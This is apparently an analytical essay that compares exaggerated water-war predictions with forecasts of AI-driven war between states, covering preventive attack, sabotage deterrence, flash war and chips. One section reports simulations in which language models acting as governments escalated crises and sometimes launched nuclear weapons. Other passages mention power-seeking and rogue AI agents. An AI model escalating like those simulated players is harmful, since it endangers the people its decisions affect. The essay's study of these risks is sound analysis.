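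The sceptics have incentives too. A scholar can build a reputation by debunking a famous prediction, and people who study or promote cooperation have reason to say that it works. The World Bank employed Serageldin when he made his prediction, and also helped fund the treaty database that Wolf used to dispute it. A forecaster at a water charity or an AI company may have a motive to exaggerate and still be right.

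Incentives are also hard to separate from ordinary errors of judgement. Allouche (2026) observes in *Water Nationalism, Climate Anxiety, and the Myth of the Coming Water Wars* that stories about water wars often appear when droughts are in the news. Editors may choose these stories because they sell, but people also tend to overestimate dangers that come easily to mind, so honest writers would probably produce the same pattern. Incentives probably explain which predictions became famous better than they explain why people made them.

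### Whether the warnings prevented the wars

A forecaster can reply that the wars didn't happen because governments acted on the warnings. This defence is reasonable in principle, since a warning that helps prevent a war will look wrong afterwards. If it were true, we might expect more violence before the warnings than after them, and more trouble on rivers where governments did nothing.

There were no water wars in the 30 years before Sadat's warning of 1979, and there have been none since, so the warnings did not end a series of such wars. But 30 years is too short a period to show that the risk was low. If the chance of a water war had been 2% a year, there would still have been a 55% chance of having none in those 30 years.

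Smaller clashes are more common than wars, so they make a better test of the defence. Pryor found that armed conflicts over water were much more frequent between 1950 and 1974 than between 1975 and 2000, but the number was roughly the same in both periods when the Jordan basin and Israel's clashes with its neighbours were excluded. The Israeli incidents in the Oregon State data all happened before 1971, years before the famous warnings, so the warnings can't have brought them to an end.

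Governments signed more water agreements in the 1990s, when the warnings were at their height, than in any of the four decades before. This is probably the best evidence that the warnings led governments to act. But the Soviet collapse may also explain the increase, because it turned internal rivers into international ones and gave the new states reason to make agreements. Several of the treaties that people credit with keeping the peace, including those on the Nile (1959) and the Indus (1960), are also much older than the warnings.

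Treaties don't seem to explain the absence of water wars. Issues in Science and Technology reported in about 2012 that fewer than half of the world's shared rivers had a treaty on any use of the water other than transport. None of the others had produced a war. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since countries are less likely to negotiate a treaty on a small river that nobody is arguing about. But the Nile is heavily disputed and has attracted more warnings than perhaps any other river. Its countries have been negotiating since 1999 without agreeing on a treaty for the whole basin, and they have not gone to war over it. Strong treaties may well reduce lesser disputes, as Tir and Stinnett found.

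The defence is more convincing for private pressure at a particular moment than for speeches about the next century. American diplomats who urged restraint on Israel in 1965 and mediated between Israel and Jordan in 1979 may have prevented something worse. There is much less reason to think Serageldin's sentence did. Someone could still argue that, without the warnings, the risk would have risen as world water use nearly tripled between 1950 and 2000. Nobody can disprove this, but supporting it would require evidence that a particular government changed its plans because of a warning.

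### A bad forecast and a reasonable warning

Advice can be good even when the forecast behind it is wrong. Suppose a war over a river would cost 100 times as much as preventing it. Prevention is then worthwhile, on average, whenever the probability of war is above 1%. If the probability is just above 1%, a government is right to pay for prevention in every case, even though a prediction of war would be wrong about 99 times in 100.

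This assumes that prevention always works. If it works half the time, the threshold rises to 2%. The result also depends on the river. An average shared river has only about a one in 5,000 chance of a water war per decade, so the expected cost of war there is 0.02. Spending 1 to prevent it would be a waste unless the project had other benefits, such as flood warnings or electricity. On the Indus, where both sides have nuclear weapons, a war could cost far more than 100 and the chance is surely higher than average. The calculation therefore supports spending a lot on a few rivers, which is much closer to Homer-Dixon's view than to Serageldin's.

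A false alarm also does harm. BICC's *Hello #WaterWars* (2018), a commentary from a German peace-research centre, argues that the fear of war between states takes money, staff and time away from water, sanitation and health programmes. Unsafe water already kills far more people than fighting over rivers does. *Issues in Science and Technology* put deaths from preventable water-related diseases at about 2 million a year. WDRG adds that treating a river as a matter of national security can close off public debate and make neighbours look like enemies. In an extreme case, this could make war more likely.

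Most of these problems come from claiming that war is likely, and officials can argue for prevention without that claim. An official who thinks the chance of war is 3% can say so and explain why a treaty or shared river gauges would cost little compared with a war. If no war follows, the official has not been shown wrong, and people will be more willing to listen next time.

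## Forecasts of AI-driven conflict and the evidence so far

Most forecasts that AI will lead to war concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks, or superintelligence, which would far surpass people at nearly all of them. Forecasters describe four routes to war. A state might attack a rival to stop it from developing AGI. A state with a decisive lead might start a war to keep or exploit it. Fast or automated decisions might turn a crisis into a war that neither side wanted. Or states might fight over the chips, energy and minerals that AI needs. No war is known to have started in any of these ways, and hardly anyone who warns of one gives a probability.

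### The commitment problem

The theory behind preventive attacks predates AI. War destroys lives and money, so if two governments can foresee roughly how it would end, both should do better by agreeing to a similar settlement without fighting. The political scientists James Fearon and Robert Powell showed how such a deal can fail when one side is about to become much stronger. The rising state may promise not to exploit its future strength, but nothing can force it to keep that promise. This commitment problem can lead the other state to fight while it still has a good chance of winning.

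Suppose two countries dispute something worth 10 a year for ten years. Country A has a 60% chance of winning a war today, and the war would cost each side 10. Fighting is worth 50 to A (0.6 × 100 − 10) and 30 to B (0.4 × 100 − 10), so both would prefer a peaceful split of 60 to 40. But suppose B will have AGI in two years, and with it a 90% chance of winning. Fighting for the remaining 80 would then be worth −2 to A (0.1 × 80 − 10), so B could take all of it. Even if B let A have everything for the first two years, A would get only 20. A therefore attacks now, although both countries would have been better off with the 60–40 split.

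Changing these invented numbers can remove the reason for war. If AGI were eight years away, B could concede enough in the meantime to satisfy A. If A lost 60 in a war today instead of 10, fighting would be worth 0 and waiting would be worth 20. A would also do better to wait if it put the chance that B's AGI would shift the balance below one in four and expected the 60–40 split otherwise.

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could make such a promise believable. They focus on a rival's worst fear, which is that the United States would use powerful AI to threaten the rival's survival. They call this "trampling." A public pledge would help only if the United States would lose more by breaking it than it would gain by trampling, and the gains might be enormous. The officials who made the pledge might also be replaced, or, even if they were sincere,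 might change their minds once they had overwhelming power. Patell and Guest suggest combining several measures, including instructing AI systems to respect other countries' sovereignty.

They doubt that any of this would fully reassure a government that was certain the United States would gain a decisive advantage and use it. But a real government would probably be uncertain on both points, so much less reassurance might be enough to keep it from attacking.

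### Sabotage as a deterrent

Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang think the threat of preventive attack could keep the peace. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), they call their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

The center's AI Safety Newsletter sets out the reasoning. A state that builds superintelligence could undermine its rivals' security if it keeps control of the system and endanger every state if it loses control, so its rivals have a reason to stop the project either way. They could secretly sabotage the system's training, launch cyberattacks or physically damage data centres. A government that expected such attacks would not try to dominate.

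Hendrycks and colleagues confidently forecast sabotage, writing that states "will act to disable threatening AI projects". This is less clearly a forecast of war, which they hope the threat of sabotage will prevent. They set no date, and the forecast applies only if some state makes a bid for dominance.

Michael Mazarr, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, doubts that the threat would be credible. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Spies would struggle to tell how close a rival was, and there would be no obvious threshold for striking. A state might also reach superintelligence before its rival attacked, then use it to block the attack. Mazarr and two RAND colleagues had earlier warned of a "hair-trigger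 balance of AI terror", in which each side watched the other with near paranoia.

Mazarr also thinks MAIM gets the Cold War backwards. Mutual assured destruction kept the peace because neither side could strike first without suffering retaliation, whereas MAIM relies on both sides being ready to strike first.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) raise a different objection in *Against racing to AGI*. They argue that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, deterrence would rest only on the threat of missile strikes, which they consider dangerously unstable. They still see some value in deterrence because it would slow both sides down.

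Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply to the critics that capable states would probably threaten sabotage anyway, so the useful question is how to make the threat stabilising. This may be true of covert sabotage, which is cheap and easy to deny, but it is much less convincing for missile strikes on a nuclear power.

Mazarr's alternative of mutual restraint and stronger defences depends on his forecast that superintelligence will arrive in "a thousand incremental steps" and unevenly across fields. If so, no single moment would give a rival reason to panic. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, are less sure that progress will be incremental. They think AI's large role in building newer AI may be the early stage of a self-reinforcing acceleration. Preventive war, they argue, would be most likely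 if a rival could see such an acceleration under way.

Much also depends on what China's leaders believe. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a paper from IAPS, an AI policy institute in Washington, assumes that China will track American progress closely, with the help of capable spies. It adds that doubts about whether today's kind of AI will lead to superintelligence seem more common among influential people in China than in the United States. A government that shares those doubts has little reason to start a war over a data centre.

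### RAND's low estimate of preventive war

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, made the most direct attempt to judge how likely a preventive war is. They worked through three scenarios and concluded that the probability is "low in absolute terms", without giving a number. RAND's revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusion. The newsletter Import AI quotes the four variables behind it:

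- what kind of shift in the balance of power leaders expect
- how well the available forms of preventive attack would work
- what those attacks would cost
- how far leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable anyway.

The invented example above shows why the first three matter. The fourth matters because a state gives up less by fighting now if it expects to fight its rival eventually. According to the RAND analysis, the danger is greatest when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages quickly, and expect both to last. Import AI points out that people who convince governments that AI will be extremely powerful may make an attack more likely.

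Burdette and Demelash also found that a state is more likely to go to war to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. This makes sense, because a state trying to prevent a monopoly would have to attack a strong rival over a monopoly that might never happen. A state that already had AGI would know what it could do, and might expect its new weapons to reduce its losses in a war.

*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) collects several more views, commissioned by RAND and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. In one chapter, the RAND analyst Karl Mueller argues that an AI race can cause a war only if something about the race makes leaders more interested in using force and they then decide that the likely results are worth the risks. He thinks leaders' beliefs about AGI will matter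 more than how close it really is.

Mueller suggests that China might prefer to let an American project go ahead, then steal the results of the expensive pioneering work and try to put them to better use. In that case, bombing the laboratory would be counterproductive.

Mueller counts cyberattacks, sabotage, assassinations and missile strikes as preventive attacks. Most of these fall far short of war, so the chance that some government will secretly damage a rival's AI project could be much higher than RAND's low estimate for war.

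Rendall and colleagues list reasons for doubt similar to RAND's. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, an attack might not destroy the programme, and it is hard to imagine a state risking nuclear war over a rival's "ostensibly harmless activity". But they note that the United States risked nuclear war in 1962 over Soviet missiles in Cuba.

Past attacks on nuclear programmes give some support to the low estimate. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025. None of the three countries attacked had nuclear weapons. American officials considered attacking the Soviet and Chinese nuclear programmes early in the Cold War, but the United States never did. The countries now leading in AI, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons.

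### Game models of the race

Several researchers have modeled the race as a formal game. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND study (Abraham, Kavner and Moon 2025), models two countries that each choose, without knowing the other's choice, whether to develop AGI at a normal pace or speed up by spending less on safety. Exactly one of them gets AGI first. If both think the advantage of being first exceeds the risks of haste, both tend to speed up, even when they would be better off slowing down together. If they think the risks are greater, an agreement to slow down becomes more stable, though they may still race.

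Neither country can attack the other in this game, so it helps to explain why states would race but not why they would fight.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) compares the AGI race with a nuclear standoff. In the standoff, a first strike is worthwhile only if the prize is worth more than

V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

where π is the chance of destroying the enemy's weapons before it can retaliate, D is the damage if the strike fails and I is the cost of striking. If I is 1, D is 100 and π is 0.5, the prize must be worth more than 102. If D rises to 1,000, the prize must be worth more than 1,002. Fear of retaliation therefore discourages attack.

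The AGI race in the paper has no equivalent of retaliation. Waiting doesn't reduce the chance of a global catastrophe, because a country's rival may cause one anyway. Expecting a worse catastrophe therefore doesn't make either country more cautious about deploying AGI. This is a good reason to worry about recklessness but a weaker reason to expect war, because "preemption" here means deploying AGI first, and a country that lost the race would still have its missiles.

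In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, RAND added a game in which the United States and China can attack each other's projects (Root, 2026). In the model, the two countries mostly end up sabotaging each other, and the option of a preemptive strike makes the contest less stable. This resembles the world that Hendrycks and colleagues describe, but a game can't show that real governments would value the outcomes as Root assumes.

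*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), also from RAND, recommends that the United States lower the risk by making its AI industry harder to disable and preparing to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons. A rival would then gain less by attacking first, and the United States would have less to fear from coming second in AI development.

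### War by a state with a decisive lead

Some forecasters think the first state to reach superintelligence could dominate all the others. Hendrycks and colleagues compare that state to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) point out that this belief undermines the case for racing. If superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, and states care most about survival, a race to build it must raise the risk of war between great powers.

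Fearon disputes the premise in his chapter of the RAND and Perry World House collection. Until nuclear weapons existed, a country had to defeat an enemy's army before it could destroy the enemy's cities. Now even a weak country with nuclear weapons can destroy cities while losing on the battlefield. North Korea has 7% of America's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Fearon argues that AGI wouldn't change this, even if it multiplied a country's economy.

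To escape this situation, the leading state would need either a first strike that destroyed all the other side's nuclear weapons or an almost perfect defence. Fearon thinks both unlikely. A first strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden weapons at nearly the same moment, and nobody could rehearse it realistically. If it required 100 independent hits, each with a 99% chance of success, the chance that all succeeded would be about 37%. The defender could also add decoys cheaply.

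Missile defence has a similar problem, because even a perfect shield would not stop a country from smuggling bombs in or releasing them from underwater vehicles near a port. Fearon notes that Russia's worries about American missile defence already seem to have contributed to its development of Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo.

His argument applies only to attacks on countries with well-hidden nuclear weapons. He accepts that AGI could help a state beat a non-nuclear opponent, or seize land that a nuclear power does not consider vital. China, for example, might use better targeting to disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. On balance he expects AI to favour defenders, since attackers have to cross open ground under fire. So it is easier to imagine the leading state attacking a weaker country without nuclear weapons than attacking its main rival. Such a war might not need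 AGI, since strong states have often attacked weak ones without it.

Fearon also admits that fear of a weapon could do damage even if the weapon would not work. A country that thought its nuclear deterrent was failing might build more weapons, or be quicker to use them in a crisis.

### Escalation that nobody intended

Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who previously worked at OpenAI, warns of a "flash war", by analogy with the stock market's flash crash of 2010. In such a war, one side's automated system would react to a perceived threat, the other side's system would react to that, and serious fighting would be under way before any leader understood what was happening. Hotlines might be too slow to stop it. Brundage thinks several kinds of AI crisis are likely without better safety standards, including flash war, preemptive war, terrorism and loss of control over AI. He gives the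 end of 2027 as the date for AI that does almost every valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people, but he gives no date for a war.

The political scientist Sarah Kreps argues in the same collection that slow, secretive development is more dangerous than fast development, because states are most likely to misjudge each other when they don't know what a rival's AI can do. She would therefore prefer a quick and fairly open race, and hopes that AGI will help leaders foresee how a crisis might escalate. But she assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, and progress since then has been much closer to Brundage's schedule. A fast race has also not made the leading companies or governments noticeably more open.

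Mueller cites strong historical evidence that wars do not start by accident. Leaders have generally chosen to fight, even when they badly misjudged the result. Brundage would reply that this evidence comes from a time when people had hours or days to decide. That is a fair point about battlefield systems that already fire within seconds, but it applies less to nuclear weapons, because the American and Chinese presidents agreed in 2024 that humans should control any decision to use them. Rendall and colleagues are only partly reassured, because a weaker nuclear power that feared a surprise attack might automate its response, as the Soviet Union partly did with its "dead hand" system.

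AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* goes further than most sceptics and says that AI will not start a nuclear war "anytime soon". The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists is gloomier. In 2026 it set its Doomsday Clock at 85 seconds to midnight, the closest ever, with AI in nuclear decision-making among its concerns. The clock is a symbol rather than a probability, so nobody can score it as a forecast.

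### Chips, minerals and Taiwan

Advanced AI requires chips that only a few companies can make. According to Brundage, American firms such as Nvidia design most of them, factories in Taiwan and South Korea make them, and the Dutch company ASML supplies essential machinery. Hoover Institution (2026) also lists electricity, skilled workers and up to $9 trillion of investment over five years among the possible limits on the AI race.

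Taiwan is the obvious place where a contest over chips could become a war, because China claims the island and the United States might defend it. Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to make a crisis there more likely to end in war, but they do not say how much more likely.

Seizing Taiwan's chip factories would probably be a poor way to get chips. The factories depend on foreign machines, materials and engineers, and fighting could easily wreck them, so China, like an invader who captures oil wells, might gain little usable production. But a government could attack to deny chips to its rival, which requires only that the factories stop working. China could also invade for nationalist or military reasons, as it might have done before anyone cared about AI. If a war began there, historians would have to judge whether chips were a main cause or just made the island more valuable.

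Countries have so far competed for AI's inputs through trade restrictions, including American controls on chips and Chinese controls on rare earths. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) divides the American–Chinese race into four phases: both countries are pursuing AGI, one is on the verge of it, only one has it, and both have it. It warns that the phases may be difficult to tell apart if AGI has no clear starting point, which would also make it hard for either government to know when it would be too late to attack.

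### Probabilities and deadlines

The table gives the main forecasts in their authors' terms.

| Route to war | Forecaster | Likelihood | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack to stop a rival's AGI | Hendrycks and colleagues | States "will" disable threatening projects | None |
| Attack to stop a rival's AGI | Burdette and Demelash | War "low in absolute terms" | None |
| Attack to stop a rival's AGI | Rendall and colleagues | Possible, with reasons for doubt | None |
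| War to keep a monopoly on AGI | Burdette and Demelash | Low, but higher than for preventing one | None |
| First strike on a nuclear power | Fearon | "Not likely" | None |
| Flash war or other AI crisis | Brundage | Some crisis "likely" | None for war |
| Nuclear war started by AI | AI Frontiers | Will not happen | "Anytime soon" |
| War over Taiwan | Rendall and colleagues | An AI race raises the chance | None |

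None of these forecasts has both a number and a date, and surveys don't fill the gap. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts, which Rendall and colleagues cite, 40% of researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. That question was about how AI systems might behave, not whether states would fight. In a survey that the Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank, published in February 2025, about 40% of the strategists and other experts expected a world war within ten years. But the question covered war from any cause, so some respondents may have had in mind a war over Taiwan or Ukraine that AI did nothing to cause.

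A narrower forecasting question would be more useful, such as how likely it is that, by the end of 2030, one state will openly use armed force against another's data centres, chip factories or AI laboratories with the stated aim of slowing its AI development. A separate question could cover war, defined by a threshold of 1,000 battle deaths.

### Crises played by language models and people

Researchers have tested how AI systems behave when making a government's decisions in a simulated crisis. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had language models play eight fictional countries over 14 turns. On each turn, every country chose from 27 kinds of action, from talks to nuclear attack. All five models tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly, and in a few cases a model launched nuclear weapons.

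Newer models have not been more peaceful. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London set three of them against each other in 21 simulated nuclear crises. In 95% of the games, at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon, meaning one intended for military targets.

This is alarming if governments plan to let such models make decisions, but it is poor evidence of what governments themselves would do. Real leaders have been through many crises since 1945 without using a nuclear weapon. The models faced no real consequences, and may have learned how crises unfold from novels and strategy papers, which tend to feature escalation because restraint is less interesting to read about. Researchers also chose the scenarios and the available actions, and different choices might have led to different behaviour.

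In *Human vs. Machine*, Max Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared national-security experts with language models more directly, by giving both the same fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models agreed with the experts on many broad choices but differed on particular actions, and could be more aggressive. Telling the models that the players were all pacifists, or all aggressive sociopaths, made no significant difference to the models' choices. So a model's answer is a bad guide to how a particular government would act, though it could still influence a real decision if tired officials followed the model's advice.

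RAND has run exercises with people only. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes one in which participants had to advise the American government on how to respond to the development of an AGI. Those who thought AGI would give its first owner a lasting advantage recommended more aggressive action, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. This fits Burdette and Demelash's view that leaders' beliefs about AGI drive the risk.

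In another exercise, a simulated committee of the National Security Council, which advises the American president, faced a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. RAND's *Infinite Potential* series reports that working out who was responsible was essential to planning the international response. A real government might blame a rival for an attack that no state had ordered. The exercises can reveal such problems but can't show how often these would lead to war, because the participants only gave advice and knew that nobody would die.

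### AI as weapon, casualty and trigger

The Pacific Institute's three categories for water's role in violence also apply to AI. AI is a weapon when an army uses it to fight, a casualty when someone attacks AI facilities, and a trigger when states fight over AI itself. Only conflicts of the last kind would support the forecasts of AI-driven war.

AI is already being used in war. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. Maven, a targeting system from the American company Palantir, helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours during that war, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. NonZero Newsletter reports that the school seems to have been on the list of opening-day targets that Palantir's software processed.

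It is still unclear how far AI was to blame. Newsweek cites press reports in which American officials blamed outdated intelligence, warnings that were ignored, and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not published its findings by late November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly used Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision on a strike and that he did not know whether Claude had played any role in this one.

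The strike is strong evidence that AI can speed up killing and may make terrible mistakes easier, but not that AI causes wars, because the United States and Israel did not attack Iran over AI. Fast targeting may still have made the war look easier, and so made leaders more willing to start it. Testing this would require records of what those leaders expected before the war.

The same war damaged data centres. In early March 2026 Amazon said that drones had hit two of its sites in the United Arab Emirates and that a strike near a third, in Bahrain, had damaged it too. These were AI facilities only in a loose sense, since they also ran ordinary computing for banks, shops and government offices. Mueller had warned in 2025 that AI facilities could become targets in wars that began for other reasons, and these strikes are a fairly good example. As AI spreads through armies and economies, such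 attacks will probably become common even if no war is ever fought over AI.

AI is not known to have triggered a conflict. No state has openly used force to stop another's AI development or to seize its chips. Secret sabotage could have happened without anyone outside the two governments knowing, and Mueller expects the source of many such attacks to be hard to prove. The public record is therefore better evidence about open war than about sabotage.

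### Water for data centres

Data centres have also caused disputes over water itself, because many evaporate water to cool their computers. The Hoover Institution lists the public backlash against "resource-guzzling" data centres among the limits on the AI race. So far, the disputes have been between residents and companies or local officials, not between countries.

Officials in The Dalles, a small city in Oregon, went to court in 2021 to keep a newspaper from learning how much water Google used. They dropped the case the following year, and the figures showed that the company had taken more than a quarter of the city's supply in 2021. People in Uruguay protested against a planned Google data centre during the severe drought of 2023, when tap water in the capital had turned salty. In Chile, an environmental court partly withdrew approval for another Google site in 2024 so that officials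 could consider the effects of climate change on the local aquifer.

Google responded in Uruguay and Chile by switching to air cooling, which needs far less water but usually more electricity. A company can also build in a wetter place or use treated wastewater. Governments have even less reason to fight over water for data centres than for farms, because data centres need much less and their owners can afford to pay much more.

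## Which of the errors recur in forecasts about AI

Some of the mistakes behind the water-wars predictions recur in forecasts of AI-driven war. Many forecasters don't say when the event would happen or how large it would be, and popular versions treat rivalry as a step towards war. The more careful forecasters have mostly addressed the strongest objection to the water predictions, which is that a war would usually cost more than it gained. The trend behind the AI forecasts also looks sounder. AI has progressed faster than most people expected, whereas early forecasts of water use were far too high.

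### Vague events and dropped conditions

The World Economic Forum (2018) repeated two of the best-known statements about AI and war. Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, said that whoever won the race for AI superiority would rule the world. Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, said the race was the most likely cause of a third world war. Neither statement has a deadline or a probability. Musk's statement is also only a ranking, like Homer-Dixon's judgement that river water was the renewable resource most likely to start a war. The most likely cause of a third world war could still have only a 1% chance of starting one.

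Specialists are more precise, but it is often unclear what would make their forecasts correct. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Brundage calls "an international crisis (or worse)" the likely result of the way companies and countries now develop AI. His examples of a crisis include a terrorist attack with a biological weapon, so the forecast could be correct without any fighting between states. In the same collection, Mueller defines preventive attack loosely enough to cover everything from missile strikes to psychological warfare. This suits his purpose of advising governments on how to deter all of these, but a forecaster who borrowed the definition could claim to be right after almost any hack of an AI company.

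Forecasts also lose their conditions when they are repeated, as Serageldin's lost its "unless". In 2018 Geist and Lohn wrote a RAND paper, *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* In the abstract, which OODA Loop quotes, they warn that AI could make nuclear stability harder to maintain by 2040, and say that people need to work out how that could happen and prevent it. Browne covered the paper for CNBC under the headline *AI could lead to a nuclear war by 2040, US think-tank warns*. The headline kept "could" but left out the call for prevention. RAND had chosen 2040 as the theme for a series of papers on future security problems, but in the headline the year looks like a deadline.

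Researchers have generally stated the conditions on which their forecasts about AI and war depend. *Against racing to AGI* says that states have an incentive for preventive war if they believe AGI would give its owner a decisive advantage. RAND researchers titled a 2025 article "Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't", which makes it hard to present as a prediction of war.

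### Progress that outran the forecasts

Overestimating how fast AI improves would be the nearest equivalent to overestimating water demand, since a rival has less to fear from slow progress. Most forecasters have instead underestimated AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened.

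| Forecast | Who made it | Expected | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | Over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024 | About 2054 (median) | September 2026 |
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd, 2025 | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd, 2025 | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
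| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, underestimated AI progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that when they predicted something in six months, readers should have expected it in six to 18 months.

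Not all AI forecasts made this error. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that most of the median forecasts in one survey were fairly close. The forecasters expected a top FrontierMath score of 40% by the end of 2025, and the best model scored 40.7%. Their largest miss was on Cybench, a hacking test, where their forecast was 20 percentage points too low.

Given this record, it is unsafe to discount every alarming claim about AI just because the claims about water were exaggerated. A reader who did so in early 2025 would have forecast badly on almost every row of the table. The record also weakens reassurance that depends on AI developing slowly. Mueller, for example, did not expect AGI before the 2030s.

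But fast progress in AI does not show that a war is likely, because the war forecasts require AI to shift the balance of power between states, and so far there is much less evidence of that. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on economic output and employment by now. Mazarr expects many of AI's advantages to take years to become useful, because scientists must check discoveries and factories must make the products. If he is right, a government might see its rival's AI pull ahead long before the rival became much stronger.

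### Catching up with a leader

Water forecasters overlooked how easily a dry country could import grain or waste less. A country that fell behind in AI could similarly buy access to foreign models, copy them or steal them. Hendrycks and colleagues play down these options when they write that the leading country's advantage might last for years or indefinitely. Brundage, by contrast, thinks leading companies are far from able to stop skilled government hackers, so other states "will not be far behind, by default". Patell and Guest also point out that a rival might expect to catch up or to gain some other strategic advantage.

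Hendrycks and colleagues say that spying on most AI companies would take only one unknown flaw in Slack or the iPhone. If spies can get in easily enough to sabotage a project, they can probably also steal from it. Theft would shrink the lead that made sabotage seem necessary, which is a reason to doubt that any project's lead would last.

The best reply is that copying may be too slow. Hendrycks and colleagues describe AI systems that do AI research by themselves and fit ten years of progress into one. At that speed, a stolen model that was six months old would be behind by about five years of progress at today's pace. A thief would also need enough chips to run the model. So some of these forecasts do overlook adaptation, but that mistake matters less if AI starts improving itself very quickly.

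### The cost of attacking

People who predicted water wars seldom asked whether a country would lose more than it gained by fighting, but most researchers who write about preventive attacks on AI do consider this. Burdette and Demelash base their low estimate partly on what the attacker would lose, and Rendall and colleagues discuss the danger of attacking a nuclear power. Hendrycks and colleagues expect sabotage to begin covertly and call missile strikes on data centres "likely unnecessary".

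It is harder to judge whether a war would be worth its cost for AI than it was for water. An economist can compare the cost of a war over a river with the price of desalination, but nobody knows what a monopoly on AGI would be worth. The commitment problem can also make war attractive to a government even when everyone knows it will be expensive. Forecasters of AI conflict have therefore mostly avoided this error, though they could still have misjudged the costs.

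### Tense cases and talk of a race

Writers on water often generalised from the Jordan to rivers everywhere. Forecasters of AI-driven war write mostly about the United States and China, so they can hardly make that mistake, but their historical examples are still selective. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and they cite the American debate about whether to cripple China's nuclear programme. These examples show that people consider such attacks when they fear a rival's rise, but the United States carried out neither.

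Forecasts about AI clearly repeat the error of treating tension as a step towards war. American politicians describe AI as a race that someone must win. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and a congressional commission's call in 2024 for a programme like the Manhattan Project. Such statements are good evidence of rivalry, but they do little to show that war is coming. Mueller observes that there has always been plenty of hostility between leaders, yet wars between states have been rare, particularly in the past 80 years.

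Brundage makes a related error. Much of his evidence for coming crises is that AI companies cut corners. In 2023 they sometimes held back a finished model for months, but by 2025 they were giving outside testers only days or weeks. This is a good reason to expect accidents and misuse, but it is much weaker evidence that one government will attack another.

### Incentives to alarm and to reassure

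*Hydro-political hyperbole* argues that certain groups gain from alarm about water. Those groups have similar reasons to exaggerate the risk from AI, and AI laboratories and defence firms have reasons of their own.

Mueller advises the American government not to oversell AGI's military potential, because a frightened rival might attack. But he notes that companies and individuals seeking investment have "potent incentives to do the opposite". They gain by calling AGI immensely powerful, which is a premise of the argument that AGI could lead to war, even if they never mention war. A defence firm gains more directly if a government fears a rival's AI. When Alexandr Wang co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, which recommends AI-enabled weapons, he ran Scale AI, a company with American military contracts.

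Campaigners pay for some of the research. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against a race to superintelligence, supported a report on AI and nuclear risk by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS 2026). The RAND programme behind the Kreps collection receives gifts from Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, and from Open Philanthropy, a foundation also concerned about dangerous AI. FAS and RAND both say their conclusions are their own. RAND's findings support its claim, since its researchers called the probability of preventive war low.

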